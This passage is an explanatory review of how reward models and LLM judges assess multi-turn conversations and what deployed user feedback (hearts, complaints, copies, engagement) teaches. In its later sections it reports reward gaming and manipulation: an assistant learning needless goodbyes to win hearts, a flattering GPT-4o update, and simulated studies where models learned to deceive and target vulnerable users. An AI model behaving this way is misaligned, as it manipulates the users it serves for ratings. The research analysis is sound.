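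Llama-3.3-70B was right 75% of the time at 4,000 tokens here, although it was one of the four models that fell below 50% at that length in the controlled tests. Poor judgment alone can't explain a score of 0.8%, since random guessing would score 50%. Tang and colleagues found that models often stopped following the required answer format on long inputs.

Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B got their best scores on the longest inputs, probably because the mix of tasks changes with length. Summaries and safety questions make up 60% of the benchmark's items at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, there are no safety questions, and questions about single documents are the largest group.

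LongRM training has two stages. In the first, the team gets reliable labels for long inputs by finding the relevant passages and having a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. The model being trained then learns to reach the same verdict from the full input. In the second stage, several judges score each answer separately, and a variant of DPO trains the model to prefer explanations that fit the majority's verdict over those that contradict it.

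Better formatting must explain some of the recovery, but readable guesses would score only 50%, so a score of 87% also requires better judgment. At 8,000 tokens, however, the four models that received the full training were still right only 52% to 55% of the time. The paper reports that its small models outperform much larger ones, and this holds for the overall score, where the trained Qwen3-8B reached 43.9 against 42.7 for Qwen2.5-72B. But averaged over the six lengths, Qwen2.5-72B did better with no special training, scoring 65.5% against 63.9% for the best LongRM model.

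### Notes on a long conversation

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the same research group's next benchmark, includes 800 dialogue items. Some assistants handle conversations with hundreds of turns by keeping notes, which they update after each turn and answer from instead of rereading the conversation. In each dialogue item, the judge sees the conversation, two versions of the notes as they developed, and the answer that each version led to. The team made the worse version by skipping the updates for several turns. The judge therefore rates an assistant's record of the conversation, not how well the assistant talked to the user.

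Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest dialogue accuracy of the 13 models, at 68.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 67.1%. These are averages, and accuracy differed greatly between two note-taking systems, Mem0, which writes plain summaries, and A-Mem, which adds topic tags to them. The table shows Opus 4.5's accuracy.

| Note-taking system | Skipped updates led to a wrong answer | Both answers were right |
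|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 64.1% | 45.9% |
| A-Mem | 70.6% | 84.3% |

None of the 13 judges reached 50% accuracy on Mem0's notes when both answers were right. The labels may partly explain this, because the benchmark's criteria favour concise notes and skipping updates tends to make notes shorter. If the shorter notes still lead to the right answer, a judge has some reason to prefer them. In a separate comparison on the dialogue task, judges were more accurate when the notes had tags, which give judges a short guide to a long record.

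The team also tested whether the judges' choices changed when the two candidates swapped places. The judges mostly kept their choice when only one candidate had a correct answer, but tended to favour whichever came first when both were correct. In a related test, most of the judges became inconsistent once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens.

Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring either answer, but accuracy alone can't reveal it. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 40% of pairs regardless of content and gets all the others right. It will score 80% (60% plus half of 40%), and its mistakes will look like ordinary errors. A developer who uses such a judge to label training data can run it on each pair in both orders and drop the pairs where its choice changes.

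### Counselling, and choosing among several replies

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a last-reply test based on 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour. The cases are partly real and partly simulated, and each has six sessions. The judge reads a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest messages, then chooses among possible replies by the counsellor.

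The correct choice is always the counsellor's reply from the original case. Language models wrote the alternatives and were told to include a subtle fault from a list of 21 complaints therapy clients make, such as feeling judged. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs without seeing the labels and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. These results support the labels, but a judge could also score well by recognising the style of the original replies. The team removed alternatives that were much longer or shorter than the original reply, but length is only one such clue.

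About half of the benchmark's roughly 13,900 items are pairs. The rest test best-of-N selection, where the judge has to prefer the original reply to every alternative. If a judge prefers the original to each of $k$ alternatives with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets the item right with probability $p^k$. The last column of the table shows this probability for four alternatives.

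| Model | Pairs | Best-of-N | Best-of-N if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78.0% | 73.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 62.7% | 49.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.1% | 40.0% | 18.0% |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop from pairs to best-of-N as a sign that pairs overestimate how well these models judge. But any judge that makes mistakes will usually score lower when it has to avoid four of them at once, and guessing falls from 50% to 20%. All 16 models in the benchmark did better than independent errors would predict. Their mistakes cluster, so on some prompts the original reply beats every alternative, and on others it loses to several. (The paper calls the format "Best-of-4" but describes four losing replies. With three, the prediction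 for the leading model would be 64.6%, still below its actual score.)

Best-of-N accuracy is still worth measuring, because developers often use a reward model to pick one reply from many. DeepSeek would be a better choice for that job than GPT-4o mini, although it is worse at comparing pairs. The paper also reports that the drop is especially large for LLM judges, but in its own results the average drop is smaller for them (21 points) than for reward models that output a single score (25 points).

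Later sessions weren't consistently harder. The leading model's average over the two formats rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, perhaps because the summaries had already filtered out less important details. Giving GPT-4o mini reference material on therapy raised its best-of-N accuracy to 65.8%, whereas asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 57.8%.

### Full history or one good question

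Judges that read a full conversation fail most clearly on quite short conversations. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 test conversations averaging five turns and about 1,200 words. To answer the last message well, a model has to follow an instruction from the first turn, recall a detail such as a nut allergy, return to an earlier draft, or stick to something it said before. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41% of the items.

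The team first gave an LLM judge the full conversation, the reply and the general criteria for that type of item. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched human raters' only 37.3% of the time (36.0% in the paper's text). Human reviewers then wrote a yes-or-no question for each item, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 94%.

The six tested models passed about 23% of the items on average, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with people about 77% of the time, far more than the actual judge's 37%. The actual judge must have been far too lenient. If it passed every reply that people passed, it must also have passed about 82% of the replies they failed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that models which can't answer these messages themselves can't reliably mark other models' answers. GPT-4o, one of the judges, passed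 only 12.5% of the items when it was tested.

By contrast, 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. A person has already read the conversation, worked out what matters and turned it into a specific question that needs only the final reply, so the question doesn't make the judge better at reading conversations. This method works for a fixed benchmark, but it can't directly score millions of new conversations during training unless a model can write the questions as well as a person does.

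*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, March 2026) reports that switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement with people by more than five percentage points. Gupta and Siegel also revised 54 items, partly by tightening the questions, so the gain may not come from the new judge alone. They don't repeat the full-history test, which would be interesting to rerun because models have become much better at the task itself, with a top score of 75.5% on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard. If the earlier explanation is right, a judge that can do the task should also be better at marking it.

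*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to 452 spoken conversations, with 1,712 specific criteria. The best of six judges, o4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.87 with human graders, and the weakest reached 0.77. These judges read only the text of the final reply, so they didn't have to follow the conversation either. The kappas measure agreement on single criteria, but a reply passes only if it meets all of its criteria, nearly four on average. If each verdict is right 93% of the time and errors are independent, all the verdicts on a reply will be right about 76% of the time. The final result will be right somewhat more often, because a wrong verdict on one criterion doesn't change the result if the judge correctly fails the reply on another.

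### Why judges miss things

Developers often train reward models on short inputs. For *MUSIC*, Li and colleagues removed every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens. A model with an input limit must reject or truncate any conversation that exceeds it. If the beginning is cut, the input no longer mentions the nut allergy, so both dessert lists look fine.

A longer input window doesn't solve the problem by itself. The LongRM team used two standard methods to extend Con-J-Qwen2-7B's input limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Both improved its accuracy somewhat on long inputs but lowered it significantly on RewardBench's short pairs. They also found that models gave too little attention to the passages that should have decided the answer.

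The position of an error also affects whether a reward model catches it. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in long replies rather than long histories. A false statement or harmful content was inserted at different places in replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the other reply in each pair had a true or harmless statement in the same place. GPT-4o became less accurate as replies got longer, and it missed errors in the middle most often. A Skywork reward model that outputs a single score was less affected by length, but it caught errors near the end much more reliably than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suspect it learned this from training pairs, which usually differ towards the end. If this bias carries over to conversations, a mistake in an early turn will barely affect the score.

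Their training experiment only partly supports the idea that short inputs are the main cause. They trained LLM judges and models that output a score on pairs from four length groups. Training length made little difference to the models that output a score, but the LLM judges did better after training on longer text.

Judges can also rely on clues that have little to do with quality. In the same benchmark, preferred replies average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741, and the preferred replies come mostly from stronger commercial models. Length and the style of those models could therefore help a judge pick the preferred reply. The same clues can affect the labels, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better reply for every subject except reasoning.

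LLM judges are also less accurate when they score replies one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best reply 73.6% of the time when it saw all the candidates together, but only 40.8% when it scored them separately, because it often gave several replies the same score. Such ties would give GRPO little training signal.

### Whole conversations and newer judges

Most of the models in these tests are now old. Long-RewardBench and Long-form RewardBench tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer versions have also replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results are still useful for small reward models built on the same Llama and Qwen models, but they don't show what current judges can do.

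*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of whole conversations. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same document about machine learning, medicine or finance, but one has a single flaw in one turn, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction. The other contains a similar test that the assistant handles correctly, so a judge can't find the flawed conversation just by spotting a test. To get credit, a judge must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

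GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations. About 54% of the 1,200 candidate pairs passed all the filters. The researchers inspected 120 pairs themselves and rejected 17 as ambiguous or wrong. They also removed the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, where bad labels were most common.

The team calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by fitting a Bradley–Terry model of judges against pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, and the open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. In the fitted model, if gpt-oss-20b has a 1% chance of getting a pair right, Gemini has about a 91% chance. The ratings show that judges differ enormously on this task, though not how often each judge is right overall. The weaker judges often named evasiveness as the flaw, whatever had gone wrong.

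The choice of generator also affected the ranking. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, it rose from 11th place to third, and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. Gemini was first both times. Opus 4.7 did not match the accuracy of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, with any of four rewritten prompts, so a newer model isn't always a better judge.

*RankJudge* comes closest to testing conversation-level judgment. It confines each flaw to one turn, which makes the correct label clear but leaves out gradual drift and choices between a slow, careful assistant and a quick one that makes a small mistake. The ranking of judges also changed when they scored each conversation from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the original.

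Comparisons from 2026 between model judges and people suggest that the question asked matters as much for judges as for human raters. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human majority on whether a conversation's tone had changed, with a kappa of 0.89. The judge in *ToolTurns* reached 0.68 on whether an agent had completed the task and 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue, though people often agree no better with each other about quality.

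Other checks are less informative. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), GPT-5's verdicts on replies in multi-turn chats matched one researcher's in 74 of 80 cases, an encouraging result, but one based on a single person's judgments. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 among LLM judges, but they may agree only because they make the same mistakes.

### From accuracy to training

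An accurate reward model won't necessarily improve conversations. If it ranks 90% of ordinary pairs correctly but badly overrates one unusual kind of reply, training can make such replies common.

*PRMB* partly tests whether its ranking of reward models predicts how well they choose replies. For each new counselling prompt, a model wrote 16 replies, and each reward model picked one. Higher-ranked reward models picked replies more similar to the counsellor's actual reply, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Rankings from the general benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted this similarity nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.63. The reported significance levels imply that the test covered only nine reward models. Similarity to the counsellor's reply is close to what *PRMB* already rewards, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that clients would be better off.

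LongRM also used its reward model to train a language model. The language model generated two answers to each of 4,000 prompts about long documents and was then fine-tuned on the answers the reward model preferred. Its scores improved on a separate set of long-document tasks, while a reward model made for short inputs gave no useful guidance. This shows that a reward model's accuracy on long inputs can matter in training. But the language model learned from a fixed set of its own answers, without repeatedly searching for high scores as in reinforcement learning, and it wasn't tested in conversation afterwards.

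A reward model that relies mostly on the end of a transcript could do well on last-reply benchmarks. If developers then used it to score finished conversations, it would give almost the same reward to an assistant that helped throughout and one that wasted eight turns before a good final reply.

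## What user feedback in deployed systems shows

People who use a deployed assistant leave signs of what they thought of it, and developers can collect these far more cheaply than raters' labels. Unlike most raters, users have their own goals and are affected by the results. But they aren't trying to label data, and each sign has several possible causes.

| Sign | Usual reading | What else could produce it |
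|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, heart or stars | The user liked the reply | Politeness at the end of a chat, or pleasure at being flattered |
| Regenerated answer | The reply was poor | Curiosity about alternatives, or wish for a different story |
| Complaint in the next message | The reply missed something | A vague request, a change of mind, or a mistake by the user |
| Copying | The reply was useful | A format people tend to copy, such as code or a draft |
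| Long conversation | The user enjoyed it | Repeated failures, or simply faster replies |
| Return visit | The service was worth using again | Habit, lack of an alternative, or dependence |

The same action can even indicate satisfaction in one setting and dissatisfaction in another. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied search pages with an AI-written summary at the top. Search engines have long treated more than 30 seconds on a linked page as a good sign. When the link appears below an AI summary, a visit that long may mean that the summary left the question unanswered, or that it made the user curious about something else. The team therefore collected users' own ratings of the summary for 6,589 searches and trained a language model to interpret each action in its context.

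### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart reactions that people can leave on replies by Meta's AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The link is weak, since a user who gave a heart to one reply in ten had only 8% higher odds of returning than one who gave none, which would turn a 40% chance into about 42%. The link may also only reflect that people who already like the product give more hearts.

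The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They used it to score ten versions of the assistant, none trained directly for hearts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. They then trained the assistant on this score alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

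| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

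The extra goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If a reply with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as usual, raising the share of such replies by two percentage points adds only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. But both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. Rewarding replies that people like as they leave does not encourage an assistant to continue a useful conversation.

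### Complaints in the next message

Users comment on replies in their own words much more often than they press a feedback button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of logs from the site behind Chatbot Arena. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback on the reply before them, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of this feedback was negative.

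These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. Rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail counts as negative feedback. In WildFeedback, another dataset drawn from WildChat, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in only 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%.

Training on praise could teach a model to comply with improper requests. Messages that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for agreeing to an improper request.

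The team tried to learn from complaints instead. They had GPT-4o mini write better versions of replies that users had criticized, either with or without seeing the complaint. As a control, it also rewrote randomly chosen replies. They then trained two small models to imitate the rewrites. The table shows the results for WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex.

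| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticized replies, rewritten without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticized replies, rewritten with the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o mini the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but, among the three kinds of rewrite, the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice on past failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or that the training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when the request already states exactly what the user wants.

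Judging by how the data are built, the second explanation seems more likely to me than the first. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label. A rewrite with a labelled axis is a better answer to the original request. But if the user's next message instead asks for the chart in Spanish, a rewrite that follows this message teaches the model to answer an English request in Spanish.

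A reward model's ratings fit this account. When given only the original request as context, it rated the rewrite made with the complaint higher than the one made without it in just 19% of LMSYS cases.

Errors in detecting complaints may also have weakened the training data. In a test on fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o mini, the model used for detection, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

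In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs from user complaints. The rejected reply is one that a WildChat user was unhappy with. The model being trained writes the preferred reply after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. After each round of DPO, the updated model writes new preferred replies, and nobody checks that they are better than the rejected ones.

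Using all the available complaints raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of single replies, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After correction for length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, about a third of the uncorrected gain.

A rival method that used praised replies as the preferred ones made the same model worse, lowering its WildBench score to 37.9. This doesn't prove that complaints are more informative than praise, because older GPT models wrote the logged replies. The rival method therefore trained Qwen to prefer an older model's writing to its own, while DRIFT trained it to prefer its own. Running DRIFT with ordinary logged replies as the rejected ones would show how much the complaints contribute.

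### Learning from the message itself

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't classify messages as praise or complaint at all. Their method gives the model the user's next message and checks how this changes the probability of each token in the reply it follows. The credit for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \ln\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

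where $x$ is the conversation before the reply, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for one word. If the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05, "YES" gets a credit of 0.41 and the comma gets −2.3, so training penalizes the part of the reply that was wrong.

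The team trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every test, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following precise instructions. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard prompts. The two Olmo models changed by less than two points on every test. WildBench wasn't among the tests, so these results don't contradict Liu and colleagues' poor results on it.

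This method works only if the model is right to change its answer after reading the message. If a user insists that a correct sum is wrong and the model changes its answer, training makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer in its first reply. The method also can't use feedback from users who leave without sending another message, and about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations the team started with had no second message.

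### When silence isn't dislike

Copying has a similar gap. A copied reply was probably useful, but a reply that nobody copied may have been useful too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two things, each either 0 or 1:

$$\text{copy} = \text{satisfied} \times \text{inclined to act}$$

The log therefore contains no definite negative examples. How likely people are to act on a reply also depends on the kind of conversation. They copy facts into documents, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, however much they liked it.

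In the earlier example of the ambiguous request, answering at once satisfies 50% of users and asking a question satisfies 90%. Suppose 1,000 users receive each reply, and 80% of those satisfied by an answer copy it, while 5% of those satisfied by a question do.

| Reply | Satisfied users | Copies | Satisfied users among those who didn't copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 500 | 400 | 100 of 600 (17%) |
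| Clarifying question | 900 | 45 | 855 of 955 (90%) |

A reward model that treats every reply the user doesn't copy as a failure learns to score the answer 0.40 and the question 0.045, so it wrongly ranks the answer above the question.

The developer could recover the true figures of 50% and 90% by dividing by the copying rates, but the log doesn't contain those rates. There would also be 45 copied questions if only 5% of users were satisfied and 90% of those made a copy.

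ImplicitRM, the paper's method, uses two separate networks to estimate users' satisfaction and their inclination to act. It then counts each uncopied reply as partly positive and partly negative, according to those estimates. The researchers prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct, but getting them right is difficult. They tested the method on public datasets with known ratings and simulated the copying, so the results don't show how well it would distinguish dissatisfaction from a low inclination to copy in real logs.

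Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users of Meta's chatbots often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the early clarifying question that preceded it. As a result, models trained to predict thumbs-up scored wordy replies higher than questions.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, ran an early test of user behaviour as a reward signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a reward model picks the best of four candidate replies from a 6-billion-parameter chatbot. Chai compared three such reward models with no reward model, giving each option to a separate group of new users for 30 days.

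| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention improved least with the reward model that lengthened conversations the most. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real. A character might prolong a chat by ending every reply on a cliffhanger, but people may find the app more pleasant to return to when they don't have to ask for a second version of a reply.

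Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When Chai added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. For someone who wants working code, a longer conversation is usually worse, which is why CollabLLM's reward includes a penalty for length.

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project is a much larger and more recent attempt to raise engagement, covering characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta deployed eight successive models and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day live test. Nie and colleagues measured breadth, the average share of the week's periods in which a user engaged, and depth, the amount of engagement among users who engaged.

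Seven of the eight models raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The rise in breadth matters because depth could rise just from casual users leaving. Letting characters create images contributed to the gains of two early versions, so better replies weren't the only cause.

Although the goal was engagement over a whole week, the training used judgments of single replies to fixed conversation histories. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices between replies. In live use, training with histories from the latest model instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This agrees with REFUEL's finding about training on a model's own conversations.

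Version 12, the only one that failed, had been optimized unusually strongly. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

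They also decided not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Besides the bias against questions, they found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and that the models relied too much on the mood of earlier turns. They now use predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

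### Regenerated answers and the form of the reward model

LLM judges are a poor substitute for this kind of feedback. *UXBench* (2026), which draws on logs of users' reactions, found that 26 leading models judged replies too favourably. Its successor, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), compares ways of training a reward model on user feedback. The data come from a large Chinese assistant, and the team includes researchers at Tencent.

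The team used three kinds of user feedback: likes or dislikes on a reply, choices between two answers shown together, and requests for a new answer. When a user asked for a new answer, the team assumed that the later one was better. The test contained 800 pairs of replies with a known user preference.

| Form of reward model | Training signal | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one reply as good or bad | Likes and dislikes | 52.8% |
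| Bradley–Terry score | Regenerated answers | 59.5% |
| Bradley–Terry score | Choices between two answers | 61.4% |
| Reads both replies and picks one | Regenerated answers | 76.9% |
| Human annotators | – | 82.7% |

The form of the reward model mattered much more than the choice between the two pairwise signals. With the same signal, a model that read both replies together was 17 points more accurate than one that did not. With the same form of model, accuracy on the two signals differed by only 15 pairs out of 800, which could be chance.

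The poor result for likes and dislikes is harder to interpret, because the team tested them with only one type of model. The test pairs also came from regenerated answers and side-by-side choices, which favours models trained on those signals. A model that compares two replies doesn't directly produce the single score that most reinforcement learning methods need.

Hong and colleagues gave assistants a short profile of the user and used their best reward model to judge whether this improved the replies. The model rated the replies written with a profile higher in 61% to 63% of comparisons for users who give a lot of feedback or are often critical, but in only 38% to 40% for users who give little or none. Users who give little or no feedback made up 66% of the test cases. These ratings are the model's predictions rather than the users' own choices, and the model has the least evidence about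 users who rarely give feedback.

### Satisfaction won by flattery or dependence

Even perfect predictions of satisfaction might be a bad reward, because people can enjoy replies that harm them. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

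In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

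Flattery can also be selective. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely show in an average over all users. The simulations were designed to make the problem possible, so they don't show how often it arises in deployed systems.

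*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations that could weaken a user's ability to judge or decide for themselves. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, and the researchers warn that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. They had no ratings of alternative replies to the same people, so they can't say whether users liked the harmful element or something else about the conversations.

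One response is to ask for the rating later. In the RLHS experiment, shoppers stopped rewarding a misleading chatbot once they learned the outcome. A deployed assistant could ask a sample of users a week later whether its advice had worked. Few of them might answer, and those who had stopped using the assistant would be the hardest to reach. A delay helps when users learn the outcome in the meantime, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may still rate it highly months later.

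Measuring the benefit directly would help with dependence too. A tutor could be judged by a test the student takes alone, and a coding assistant by whether the program still works a month later. Companionship has no obvious measure. A company could randomly assign users to different versions and ask about their sleep, friendships or mood, but the test would have to run far longer than the seven days of Meta's tests. Complaints are a poor guide to benefit because users report only the problems they notice. In *UXBench Pro*, which started from conversations with explicit negative feedback, factual errors account for only 6.8% of the failures.

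Developers can also limit how hard they train for satisfaction. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which should stop needless goodbyes. Meta's 65% threshold only guards against training that fails to raise engagement, so a model that raised engagement by making people dependent would pass. More strictly, developers could keep time spent and return visits out of the reward and use them only to spot faults, for example when either drops suddenly after an update. An assistant would then gain no reward from taking ten turns to solve a problem instead of two.
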